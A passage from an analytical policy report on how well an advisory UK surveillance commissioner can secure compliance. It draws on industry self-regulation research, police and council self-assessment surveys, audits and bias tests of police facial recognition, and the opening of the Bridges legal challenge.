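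By 2002, Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a new management system and had a mandatory security element with third-party verification, according to an industry representative cited in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited the research with a direct role in the programme's improvement. Two academics with no powers had helped to reform an industry code by publishing an unwelcome finding, which is encouraging for an advisory commissioner. However, their evidence came from emissions reports that the law required companies to file.

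Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites that were subject to the Clean Air Act and had committed to police themselves. Sites were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Explicit threats may reduce goodwill, as Ayres and Braithwaite would expect, or firms that commit only under threat may never have been keen to follow through. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep the commitment. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation is useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

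Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, looked at pollution itself. Sites that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic material, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were clear among sites with good records, but neither was evident among sites with bad ones. A promise was informative when it came from an organisation that had already behaved well, which gives an overseer with a small staff a reason to spend less time on willing councils but doesn't help with unwilling ones.

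### Differences from police forces and AI developers

We can't apply any of these percentages to facial recognition. A broken arm is easy to count, and OSHA audits a random sample of employers' injury figures and imposes large fines for inaccurate ones. Mistaken matches are harder to count, particularly if officers never record why they stopped someone, and there is no agreed unit for the loss of privacy when a camera scans a crowd. To repeat Johnson's study with police forces, a researcher would first need a measure of compliance that didn't come from the forces.

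The people at risk also have less leverage. Workers who read about a dangerous poultry plant could demand repairs or look for another job, but passers-by cannot refuse a police camera. Johnson's results do not show how well local politicians or newspapers could stand in for the unions. Publicity about one police force could also deter far fewer others, because England and Wales have only 43 territorial forces. However, chief constables know one another, which could strengthen the deterrent effect.

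Fines may matter less to a police force than to a factory, because the force pays them from a public budget rather than profits. An order to stop using a system might influence a force more, but none of these studies tested one.

AI developers are more like the chemical companies, because they are private firms and an accident at one can damage the reputation of all. Some also depend on skilled staff who could leave in protest, so bad publicity might have some of the force it had in unionised areas. But there are too few leading developers for the statistical comparisons that King and Lenox made. The gravest harms that people fear from AI would also be rare, and King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because rare events reveal little about how well a firm is run. They used routine emissions instead, which federal law had required plants to report every year since 1987.

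## What police forces and councils reported about their own compliance

The Commissioner cannot inspect the organisations that are supposed to follow the Surveillance Camera Code, so most of what we know about their compliance comes from asking them. The Commissioner's office surveyed police forces in 2017, 2019 and 2022, and councils in 2020 and 2022. Police forces reported that most of their systems complied. But both forces and councils were assessing themselves, and fewer of them replied over time.

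### What counted as compliance

Tony Porter, who was Commissioner until the end of 2020, wrote to the heads of 46 police forces in June 2019. The forces were the 43 territorial forces of England and Wales, the British Transport Police, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary and the Ministry of Defence Police. He asked which camera systems they ran, whether each complied, and which other organisations' cameras they used.

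In the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report 2018/19* (2020), Porter set a stricter standard than merely taking the code into account. A force had to be able to demonstrate that it ran a system wholly in line with the code. Only the chief officer, or a senior officer acting for the chief, could decide to depart from a provision, and that officer had to record the reasons. The force also needed records that an outsider could check. The survey, however, collected only each force's own assessment of its compliance.

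Forces usually backed that verdict with the voluntary self-assessment tool, which Porter's office first published in 2014. It has questions on each of the code's twelve principles, with space after each set for an action plan. Cheltenham Borough Council's copy, *Self assessment tool*, explains that an organisation can largely comply with some principles and fall short on others.

A completed questionnaire shows that somebody went through the principles one by one, which makes it better evidence than a bare "yes". It does not show that the CCTV complied, because many of the forces that described theirs as non-compliant in 2019 had found this out by using the tool.

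### Police forces in 2017 and 2019

All 46 forces replied in 2019. The table gives their answers, with percentages worked out afresh from the counts.

| System | Forces using it | Said it complied | Rate | Compliance claims backed by a self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal CCTV, such as front counters | 43 | 30 | 70% | 21 (70%) |
| External CCTV, such as car parks | 38 | 28 | 74% | 20 (71%) |
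| Fixed number plate readers | 45 | 41 | 91% | 36 (88%) |
| Number plate readers in vehicles | 39 | 33 | 85% | Not given |
| Body-worn video | 45 | 42 | 93% | 36 (86%) |
| Drones | 35 | 32 | 91% | 23 (72%) |
| Other systems | 39 systems in 22 forces | 20 | 51% | 12 (60%) |

Two of these percentages differ from those in the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's annual report, which gives 56 per cent for the compliance of "other systems" and 74 per cent for the share of external CCTV claims backed by a self-assessment. For number plate readers in vehicles, the report gives only the number of forces that did not comply (six), so the 33 is the number of remaining forces.

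The improvement after 2017 was the result most favourable to the advisory design. In 2017, 67 per cent of the 42 forces with body-worn video said that it complied with the code, as did only 14 of the 25 forces with drones (56 per cent). By 2019, 35 forces had drones, but the number reporting non-compliant ones had fallen from 11 to 3. Forces were buying new equipment quickly and, by their own account, making it comply with a code that carried no penalty.

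Police forces also followed Porter's recommendation, made after the 2017 survey, to appoint a senior responsible officer to answer for compliance with the code. By 2019 every force had one except a force that said it had no cameras covered by the Act. Sixteen of these officers were assistant chief constables and 13 were superintendents. But giving an existing officer another responsibility takes few resources, and the deterrence model predicts that organisations will adopt such safeguards even without a penalty.

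The improvement may be slightly smaller than it looks. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Annual Report January 2020* (2021) compares the two surveys and warns that the office collected some of the data differently. It also found that, although more forces claimed to comply, the share using the self-assessment tool to demonstrate compliance had fallen or stayed the same in every category for which the office had figures.

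The code may not fully explain the high compliance rates. Police number plate readers have their own national standards, which some forces cited as evidence of compliance. The single national service that runs police helicopters reported full compliance.

The compliance rate was lowest for the mixed group of "other systems". These included cameras for filming public order events, cameras on dogs and bicycles, and the live facial recognition systems of the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The published figures don't show whether either facial recognition system was among the 20 that complied. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition the following year.

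Even the 51 per cent figure may overstate compliance, because forces don't have to say whether a system complies if they think the code doesn't apply to it. Twenty-four forces listed no "other systems", and Porter found that some forces counted a type of camera as covered by the Act while others did not.

Thirteen forces admitted that their internal CCTV fell short of the code, though they might have been more reluctant to tell someone who could fine them. Porter concluded that the code should by then have been as much a part of police routine as the rules on covert surveillance, but was not.

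### Police forces in 2022

Fraser Sampson, the first person to hold the joint post, ran the next survey in June 2022. It had 119 questions and went to the same 46 forces and the National Crime Agency. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The use of overt surveillance camera systems in public places* (2023) gives the response rate as 91 per cent, but its annex lists 39 respondents, which is 83 per cent of the 47 bodies surveyed. The commissioner's office seems to have divided 39 by 43, the number of territorial forces, although three of the respondents were not territorial forces. The National Crime Agency and seven territorial forces, including Greater Manchester and Merseyside, did not reply, although the office accepted answers more than three months late.

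Reported compliance had stopped rising. Of the respondents that gave a clear answer, 20 of 31 (65 per cent) said that their internal CCTV complied, and 19 of 26 (73 per cent) said the same of their external CCTV. For body-worn video the figure was 33 of 38 users (87 per cent), and for drones it was 28 of 31 (90 per cent). All four rates are a little below those of 2019, but the differences could come down to a few forces' answers. The evidence for these claims had weakened more noticeably. Only 70 per cent of the forces that said their body-worn video complied had completed a self-assessment for it, down from 86 per cent.

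The result for fixed number plate readers is unusable because the office wrote that all forces' systems complied and then, in the same paragraph, gave reasons why some did not.

This survey was the first of the three to give separate figures for facial recognition, and reported compliance was poor. Seventeen respondents said they did not use it, which leaves at most 22 users. Sixteen of those users searched the Police National Database, a shared store that includes custody photographs. Only seven forces confirmed that their facial recognition complied with the Act. Two had completed the self-assessment tool for it, and one of those had published the result. Eleven had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people's privacy.

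Fewer than half of the users of facial recognition confirmed that it complied with the code, compared with nearly nine in ten users of body-worn video. This fits the prediction that compliance will be weakest where outsiders can see least. But some forces had skipped the self-assessment because they thought it irrelevant to their kind of facial recognition, or because the Home Office ran the system. They may have misunderstood what the code covers rather than decided to ignore it.

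One force reported in the survey that its evidence-gathering cameras did not comply with the code, and that a technical problem prevented it from deleting old data as police rules require. It was looking for a solution but gave no timetable. The Commissioner published this without naming the force. A regulator with binding power could have served a compliance notice, a formal order to fix the problem by a stated date.

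### Councils in 2020 and 2022

Porter sent out his first survey of councils in February 2020, just before the pandemic came to dominate their work. About half of them, 184, replied. The 50 per cent response rate given in the office's later reports is for this survey, not the 2022 one. One council said it had no surveillance cameras, and the other 183 reported more than 80,000 between them.

The office judged compliance by whether a council had completed the self-assessment tool, and did not ask councils that hadn't whether they met the code in some other way. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner acknowledged that nobody audited the answers. Councils had completed the tool for most main town centre systems, but in other settings the completion rate ranged from 26 to 58 per cent.

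Porter wrote in a blog post for the Surveillance Camera Commissioner that he was not surprised town centres did best, because he had put a lot of work into promoting the tool for them. Persuasion seems to have worked where he concentrated it, but town centres had only 14,702 of the 80,000 cameras, fewer than the 16,901 in council housing.

His successor's office expected an upward trend in 2022, but only 143 of 354 councils (40 per cent) replied, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The use of overt surveillance camera systems in public places* (2023), which has the same title as the police report. This time the survey had separate questions on whether councils could demonstrate due regard for the code and whether they had completed the tool.

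| Where the cameras were | Councils that said they could show due regard | Councils that had completed the self-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Main town centre | 105 | 29 |
| Town hall and municipal buildings | 99 | 17 |
| Car parks (CCTV) | 90 | 21 |
| Depots | 76 | 11 |
| Vehicles | 63 | 6 |
| Care and nursing homes | 30 | 0 |

Many of the remaining councils in each row had no cameras in that setting, so they can't all be counted as failures. For example, 27 of the 143 had no main town centre system. Of the 116 that did, about 90 per cent said they could show due regard, but only 25 per cent had completed the tool. Lack of awareness doesn't explain the low completion rate, since 134 of the 143 councils said they knew about the tool.

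A council can follow the code without filling in the questionnaire, and some had published their own account of how they met the twelve principles. Other answers inspire less confidence. One council claimed to comply in its use of a technology it had never deployed. Several said they had security or ethical concerns about the maker of their cameras but did not know who the maker was. Sampson called this lack of basic information the "most alarming aspect" of the survey, as Local Government Lawyer's *Surveillance watchdog alarmed at lack of awareness among councils over CCTV equipment* reported.

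No council in either survey reported using facial recognition.

### How much the missing replies matter

Even if every answer was true, the surveys leave a wide range of possible compliance rates. In the best result outside town centres in 2020, 58 per cent of the councils that replied had completed the tool. Assuming exactly half of all councils replied, the rate among all councils could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of the others had completed it, to 79 per cent, if all of them had. For the worst result, 26 per cent, the range is 13 to 63 per cent.

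In general, if a share r of councils replies and a share c of those comply, the true rate lies between

r × c and r × c + (1 − r)

The width of this range depends only on how many councils stay silent. When half of them do, it is always 50 percentage points.

In 2022 the range was wider still. The office wrote to 354 councils, and 105 of them (30 per cent) could show due regard for a main town centre system. Adding all 211 councils that did not reply would raise the figure to 89 per cent. The police surveys are much more informative because 39 of 47 organisations replied, which leaves a range only 17 points wide.

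The true figure probably lies between these extremes. The silent councils probably did worse on average than those that replied, though nobody has measured how the two groups differed. If they had completed the tool half as often, the 58 per cent in 2020 would fall to about 44 per cent. The office suggested innocent explanations for the low response in 2022, such as council reorganisations, staff moves and out-of-date contact details. But Porter had written in his 2018/19 report that when an organisation broke the code, it was often because it lacked senior oversight, and a council where nobody is responsible for answering a letter about cameras probably isn't supervising its cameras closely either.

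The same calculation casts doubt on an earlier, higher figure. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *National surveillance camera strategy and local authorities* (2017) reported that over 90 per cent of councils had completed the self-assessment tool. Five years later, the rate for main town centre systems would have been only 73 per cent even if every council that did not answer had such a system and had completed the tool for it. Councils may have let their assessments lapse or forgotten them when staff left, or the two figures may have counted different things.

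### Outside certification

Since 2015 organisations had also been able to pay an independent certification body to audit their cameras against the code. They could start with a check of their documents and go on to a full audit. Those that passed could display the Commissioner's certification mark. Porter stressed that auditors helped organisations meet the requirements rather than penalising them for falling short.

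The scheme fell far short of its aims. According to the 2018/19 report, 85 organisations held the mark, and Porter's office expected all 400 or more councils and all 43 police forces to move towards certification within 18 months. By March 2021 about 100 organisations had it, 60 of them councils. The final count was 117, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2024). Even if all 117 had been councils or police forces, they would have made up only about a quarter of all councils and forces. Sampson closed the scheme to new applicants in July 2023 because the government was planning to abolish his office.

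Only two police forces said in 2022 that they had full certification. Among those without it, nine said they needed to improve or review their systems first, eight had never heard of the scheme and seven thought it unnecessary. Councils gave similar answers. Fifty-three said they needed to improve or review their systems, 25 saw no need for a certificate, 22 did not know the scheme existed and only nine said it cost too much.

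The mark was meant to recognise the highest standards, so a council could lack it and still comply with the code. But the answers suggest that many councils with few objections to the scheme also felt no urgency about joining it. By March 2021 no organisation had applied to have its facial recognition certified, although this was the use of cameras about which the public would have learned most from an outside audit.

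### Car parks, hospitals and shops

The Commissioner also has to encourage organisations to adopt the code when it does not bind them. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Self assessment tool* invites these organisations to follow the code's principles voluntarily. In the 2018/19 report, Porter described encouraging them as one of his biggest challenges, and said he asked himself why an organisation would adopt a code it had no legal duty to follow.

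Porter made the most progress with private car parks. The British Parking Association, a trade body, required members of its approved operator scheme to comply with the code, and 26 of its members completed the self-assessment tool and signed up to the code. So did 34 members of a rival body, the International Parking Community, which was trying to get all its approved operators to do the same. Porter's office ran certification workshops for both groups, and four British Parking Association members and two International Parking Community members then obtained the mark.

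For these car park operators the code was no longer wholly voluntary. Their trade association could attach conditions to something they wanted, which the Commissioner could not do. But the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was also a condition of membership, and it achieved little while the industry's association was unwilling to expel anyone. The number of car park operators that signed up is therefore weak evidence of how they ran their cameras.

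Elsewhere, most adopters were individual enthusiasts. Barnsley Hospital was one of the first to earn the certification mark, and its head of business security led Porter's campaign to recruit others. The Tower Bridge exhibition became the first certified entertainment venue. By 2021 some high street retailers and universities were also taking part, and Sampson warned that public bodies with a legal duty risked "being upstaged" by voluntary adopters.

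These examples show that some organisations will follow a code because they want to run their cameras well or to reassure the public. But there were very few of them. Peter Webster of the CCTV User Group, commenting on Porter's blog post about the 2020 survey, doubled the figure of 80,000 cameras to allow for the councils that had not replied. That made 160,000 council cameras, less than 3 per cent of the total, which he put at about 6 million, and nobody has surveyed the operators of the rest.

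### Cooperation without powers

Porter saw the police response to his surveys as a success for the advisory approach. In the 2018/19 report he said that all 45 chief officers had answered the 2017 survey in full. He had no enforcement powers, he wrote, "nor do I seek any", and he therefore found the response "remarkable".

Few voluntary surveys get an answer from everyone, and Porter achieved this twice. But he did not think the whole field could do without enforcement. In the same report he suggested that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees covert surveillance, might provide "effective teeth".

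Even when every force replied, the replies could be incomplete. When Porter asked in 2019 about partnerships with other camera operators, many forces left the section blank, answered vaguely or sent the information very late. Only 16 of the 46 reported any partnership with a private company, and he thought the true number was probably higher. These omissions mattered because the press had reported facial recognition at King's Cross and at the Meadowhall and Trafford Centre shopping centres. Porter concluded that chief constables did not have a good grasp of what their forces were doing with private operators. They may have been willing to disclose the partnerships but unaware of them.

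Then the replies themselves fell away.

| Survey | Asked | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 2017 | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Police, 2019 | 46 | 46 | 100% |
| Police, 2022 | 47 | 39 | 83% |
| Police drones, 2023 | Not given | Not given | 77% |
| Councils, 2020 | Not given | 184 | About 50% |
| Councils, 2022 | 354 | 143 | 40% |

One possible reason is that the government had proposed in 2021 to transfer the Commissioner's functions to the Information Commissioner, so forces and councils had less reason to cooperate with an office that might soon close. Theory would predict this when the prospect of stronger oversight fades. But the surveys had also changed. Porter had sent the police what he called a simple form, whereas Sampson's had 119 questions, including awkward ones about Chinese-made cameras. Porter had written to the senior officer responsible for cameras at each council,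 while Sampson wrote to the chief executive. Workload is a weaker explanation, since more councils had replied at the start of the pandemic.

Whatever the cause, Porter's success depended on goodwill that his successor could not count on. An 83 per cent response rate is still high, but the forces that did not respond included two of the largest in the country, and the Commissioner could only express disappointment. A legal duty to respond would have required them to answer. The Commissioner would also have needed a power to inspect forces to check whether their answers were true.

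## What auditors and observers found in live facial recognition deployments

Academics, a regulator and a national laboratory have examined police facial recognition far more closely than the Commissioner's questionnaires could. Their findings help check the forces' own accounts. Facial recognition most needed such a check, because fewer than half of the forces using it in 2022 confirmed that it complied with the code.

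### How much the police use it

London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests as a direct result of live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to the consultation the Home Office opened that December. More than a quarter of the arrests related to violence against women and girls. Ten forces in England and Wales had used the technology by then. Police were running over 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database.

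More forces began using live facial recognition in 2026. Wilding and Booth counted at least 13 in March in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, and Statewatch later named 14 in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The lists differ, and together they name 16 of the 43 territorial forces. In January the Home Secretary promised a fivefold increase in camera vans, to 50. By November the Home Office was describing an £11 million investment that would triple the number, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The two announcements may start from different totals.

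Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Met also piloted fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, mounting them on lampposts and other street fixtures. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), or one arrest for about every 2,700 people. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reported the Met's own measure of one arrest every 35 minutes, which implies about 100 hours of scanning. Some of those arrested were wanted for rape or kidnap, and 37 arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions. The Met planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

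That is a lot of arrests for 100 hours, but the count doesn't show how many officers the work took, how many of these people the police would have found anyway, or how many the courts convicted. It also leaves out people officers stopped by mistake. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) describes a volunteer with an anti-knife-crime charity whom police stopped outside London Bridge station in February 2024 and wrongly told that he was a "wanted man". Arrests can be mistakes too. According to Wilding and Booth, police arrested one man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with someone else.

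The Met also reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. The cameras may have contributed, but these figures compare the area only with itself a year earlier, so they cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of the officers who stood near them, or from a fall in crime across London.

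Police now use live facial recognition for more than finding fugitives. According to the Home Office, they stopped 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the rules of the register. The department presents this as better supervision of dangerous people, which it may well be. Police did not arrest the other 79 for a breach, so an arrest count would not include those stops.

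### Inside the Met's control rooms

The closest outside study of live facial recognition was an early one, Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). It covers the last six of ten trials that the Met held between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, observed briefings, control rooms and debriefings, while his colleague Daragh Murray led the legal analysis. The Met gave them documents and refused none of their requests to speak to staff. A public research council funded the work.

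The software raised 46 alerts during the six trials, and Fussey and Murray could analyse 42 of them.

| What happened after the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officers decided that the match was not credible | 16 | 38% |
| Officers looked for the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 | 10% |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 | 33% |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 | 19% |

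Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81 per cent inaccurate. That figure counts four people lost in the crowd as errors, although nobody knows who they were. Of the 22 people whose identity officers checked, 14 (64 per cent) were the wrong person. The error rate is far lower as a share of everyone who walks past. Computer Weekly reported that earlier versions of the Met's software averaged one false match per 1,000 people on that measure.

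The Met's main safeguard was that an officer, not the software, decided whom to stop. Officers heard this at every briefing Fussey attended, and they rejected 16 alerts. But he also saw a "presumption to intervene". Some officers in the control room radioed a description to colleagues in the street while still debating whether the match was credible, and each time the colleagues tried to stop the person. At one trial in Romford, street officers carried handheld devices that showed them the alerts. They frequently overruled the control room's decisions not to stop someone, but never its decisions to make a stop.

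Staff had to assemble each watchlist entry by hand from several old databases, and some entries were out of date. Officers sometimes stopped a person over a serious offence that the justice system had already dealt with, then made an arrest for a lesser one that would probably not have justified a place on the list. People could sometimes avoid the cameras by crossing the road, but at one site they had to take an 18-minute detour. Officers could also treat avoiding the cameras as suspicious, which makes it hard to say that those who walked past them had consented.

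The Met stated in its documents and on its website that three bodies monitored and regulated its use of live facial recognition: the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Biometrics Commissioner, which was then a separate post. When asked by Fussey and Murray, the Biometrics Commissioner's office said this role was outside its legal remit. Of the other two, only the ICO had enforcement powers, so the Met was claiming much more supervision than the law provided.

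The researchers sent the Met a draft and offered it a right of reply, which it declined. Thompson reported that the Met then attacked the findings when they came out. A chief constable who saw those headlines might hesitate to invite academics into a control room, and the Commissioner has no power that could make up for a refusal.

### Trials that could not show the benefits

Fussey and Murray found that the Met had focused on whether the software worked and had no clear plan for testing whether it helped the police. Yeung and Li (2025), in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider group of trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice. According to the Law Gazette (2025), Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, said the trials had failed to "generate clear evidence of the operational benefits" or to take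 account of the systems' social effects. In the same article, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, cited the 962 arrests as evidence that the technology was valuable.

The arrests came from police operations rather than from a test with a comparison group. In the Berlin trial, police used a watchlist of volunteers, so researchers could know exactly who walked past the camera and how many people the software missed, whereas nobody knows how many wanted people pass a camera without an alert. But a trial with volunteers can't show whether the technology reduces crime. To test that, police would have to deploy it in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, much as the American safety regulator chose workplaces to inspect.

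### A scorecard and five audits

In *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), a report from the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, Evani Radiya-Dixit drew up "minimum ethical and legal standards" for police facial recognition and found that three deployments failed to meet them. According to Biometric Update's *Minimum ethical and legal standards urged for UK facial recognition*, these were the Met's trials, South Wales Police's trials between 2017 and 2019, and that force's later test of a facial recognition app on officers' phones.

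Radiya-Dixit criticised the lack of redress for people whom the technology harmed. Computing's *Police use of facial recognition not ethical or legal* reported that the forces had also published very little about the ethnicity of those they arrested, which made it hard to tell whether the tools reinforced racial profiling. Two of the three trials had ended by 2019, and the centre's *Audit Scorecard* (2022) acknowledged that police practice had improved since. An overseer without powers could use the same method, but an outsider often cannot distinguish a force that skipped a safeguard from one that had it but never published it.

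Three years later, the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave both live and retrospective facial recognition a "high" level of assurance, the regulator's top rating. Only South Wales Police used the live version. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They found that South Wales Police could show that it had obtained its watchlist images lawfully, told the public clearly about deployments and collected no more data than it needed. They made 17 recommendations, and the main gaps they listed were clerical, such as inconsistent records of how long the forces kept data.

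The Cambridge and ICO verdicts can both be fair, since the ICO looked at a later period and tested compliance with data protection law, a narrower standard than Radiya-Dixit's. But outsiders can't examine the ICO's favourable verdict in much detail, because the published summary contains no error rates, watchlist sizes or counts of mistaken stops. The ICO withheld the full report when somebody asked for it, according to its record of the request, *IC-418086-K1W9* (2025).

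The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ICO order a compulsory audit, but South Wales Police and Gwent Police agreed to a voluntary one. Essex Police and West Yorkshire Police did the same in 2026 (ICO, *Essex Police*, 2026; ICO, *West Yorkshire Police*, 2026). This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's model, in which a regulator tries persuasion first and keeps compulsion in reserve. The audits don't show how much the power to compel influenced the forces' consent.

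Later audits were more critical. By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and found compliance "inconsistent overall", Winson reported in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. It made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. If South Wales and Gwent were two of the five, the other three forces account for 90 of the recommendations, so the first audit was a poor guide to the rest. Auditors wanted clearer senior oversight, better training and records, and more checks for accuracy and bias. They also found that forces needed to ensure that images for retrospective searches came from appropriate sources and were not kept too long. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, said a growing number of forces were adopting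 live recognition with no experience of using it in public.

### What the laboratory tests found

Auditors and observers need a controlled test with enough faces to find out whether software makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than others, because they can't tell by watching officers or reading their policies. In 2021 the Met obtained Home Office funding for such a test, and the National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software that the Met and South Wales Police used.

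The laboratory found that the results depended on the match threshold. At a setting of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, the software treated ethnic groups and both sexes about equally. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, it wrongly matched one passer-by in 6,000, and with a watchlist of 1,000, one in 60,000, as Computer Weekly reported. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches became more common and fell disproportionately on Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A police force can therefore make the same software fair or unfair by changing the threshold, which the Surveillance Camera Code does not specify.

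The Met said the results gave it the confidence to resume deployments after a pause. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which had failed the Met's earlier trials in an audit, welcomed the "substantial improvement" in accuracy. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory", according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* (2025). His claim fits the laboratory's results as long as forces keep the threshold high enough.

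Essex Police used software from a different company, Corsight, and commissioned its own field test from other academics at Cambridge. They sent 188 actors past cameras on police vans in Chelmsford, as Wilding and Booth describe. The software recognised about half of those on the watchlist. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and men than women. A Black person on the watchlist was therefore more likely to be caught than an equally wanted white person. False matches were very rare, but four of the six people affected were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If false matches were unrelated to race, a result at least this uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time, which is suggestive, but six cases are very few. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same technology separately and found a similar pattern in correct matches,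 with Black men the most likely to be recognised and white men the least, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Essex Police paused its deployments without being ordered to. It worked with the supplier, sought further academic advice, revised its procedures and then said it was confident enough to start again. It was using the cameras in Brentwood by May 2026, according to a photograph published with Ball's article. An advisory system is supposed to produce this kind of behaviour, so it would be unfair to treat the pause only as a scandal. But it was the ICO that made the pause public, in a March 2026 blog post about its audits. The ICO also urged every force to test routinely for bias, in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

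The most serious problem concerned retrospective searches. At the Home Office's request, the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. At the setting police used, the software found the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches when that person was in the database, as Biometric Update reported. When the person was not in the database, the software at a lower setting wrongly suggested a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was particularly high for Black women.

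A false match here is a lead for an investigator to check, not yet a reason to arrest anyone. Everyone who uses the database also has training from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. But the checks can fail, as they did for the man arrested for a burglary 100 miles away.

Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a biased version of the system after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint makes sense from an investigator's point of view, since a higher threshold also hides some true matches. But the people harmed by the additional false matches had no say in the decision.

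The ICO learned of the bias only about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) on 5 December. Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. In November 2026 it said that forces could begin to adopt a newly tested algorithm for retrospective searches the following year.

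### What the Commissioner could have found alone

Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has watched live deployments himself. In his November 2026 statement, he wrote that they showed "differences in practice between police forces", without saying which forces or what differences. The ICO's auditors had reached much the same conclusion about data protection that summer, after interviewing staff and inspecting records, and they could attach recommendations to their findings. Webster, by contrast, has no right to see the records that would show whether a difference he noticed was harmless.

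Anyone can watch part of a deployment from the pavement. Campaigners from the civil liberties groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch attended almost all of the Met's early trials and saw many of the stops. A Commissioner standing beside them could have read the signs, timed the detour around the cameras and counted the people whom officers stopped and let go. From there, the Commissioner could not have observed the 16 alerts that officers rejected, the radio calls that went out before anyone had decided on a stop, or the out-of-date watchlist entries.

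Fussey saw these things because the Met invited him in. His research began after the fourth trial, so he and Murray could not examine in detail how the Met had decided to hold the trials. Early advice could make the most difference to the decision to start using a technology, but police can make that decision before any outsider knows they are considering it.

To discover the bias in the Police National Database, the Commissioner would have needed the laboratory's results, and so either a power to demand them or a duty on the Home Office to hand them over. A right of entry to the control room would not have been enough, because an inspector could watch officers run searches without noticing that false matches were about a hundred times as common for one ethnic group as for another.

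## What the courts made of the code

The Commissioner cannot order a police force to change how it uses facial recognition, but a judge can rule that use unlawful. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, asked for such a ruling in October 2018, supported by the campaign group Liberty. Lawyers in the case told the judges that no court in the world had considered the technology before. The case was also the first in which judges had to decide how much weight to give the Surveillance Camera Code when police scan faces.

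### Two days in Cardiff

On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and ran live facial recognition from 8 am to 4 pm. According to the High Court's judgment in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the watchlists held 919 people: one suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The software reported ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he came within ten feet of the van and saw no sign or other warning before he got close.

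He encountered the cameras again on 27 March 2018, while protesting outside a defence exhibition. The software correctly recognised one woman, who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, but officers did not arrest her.

Bridges was not on any of the watchlists. If the cameras scanned his face, the software deleted the data at once, so nobody could check whether he had been scanned. South Wales Police accepted that it had recorded him. Both sides wanted early guidance from the court before police adopted the technology nationally. The force had by then used it about 50 times and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

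### How an advisory code can count as law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public body may interfere with someone's private life only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime. Besides Acts of Parliament, "law" here can include codes of practice and a police force's own policies, as long as people can find them, can foresee roughly how the police will use their powers, and have some protection against arbitrary decisions. There must also be an effective way to enforce the rules.

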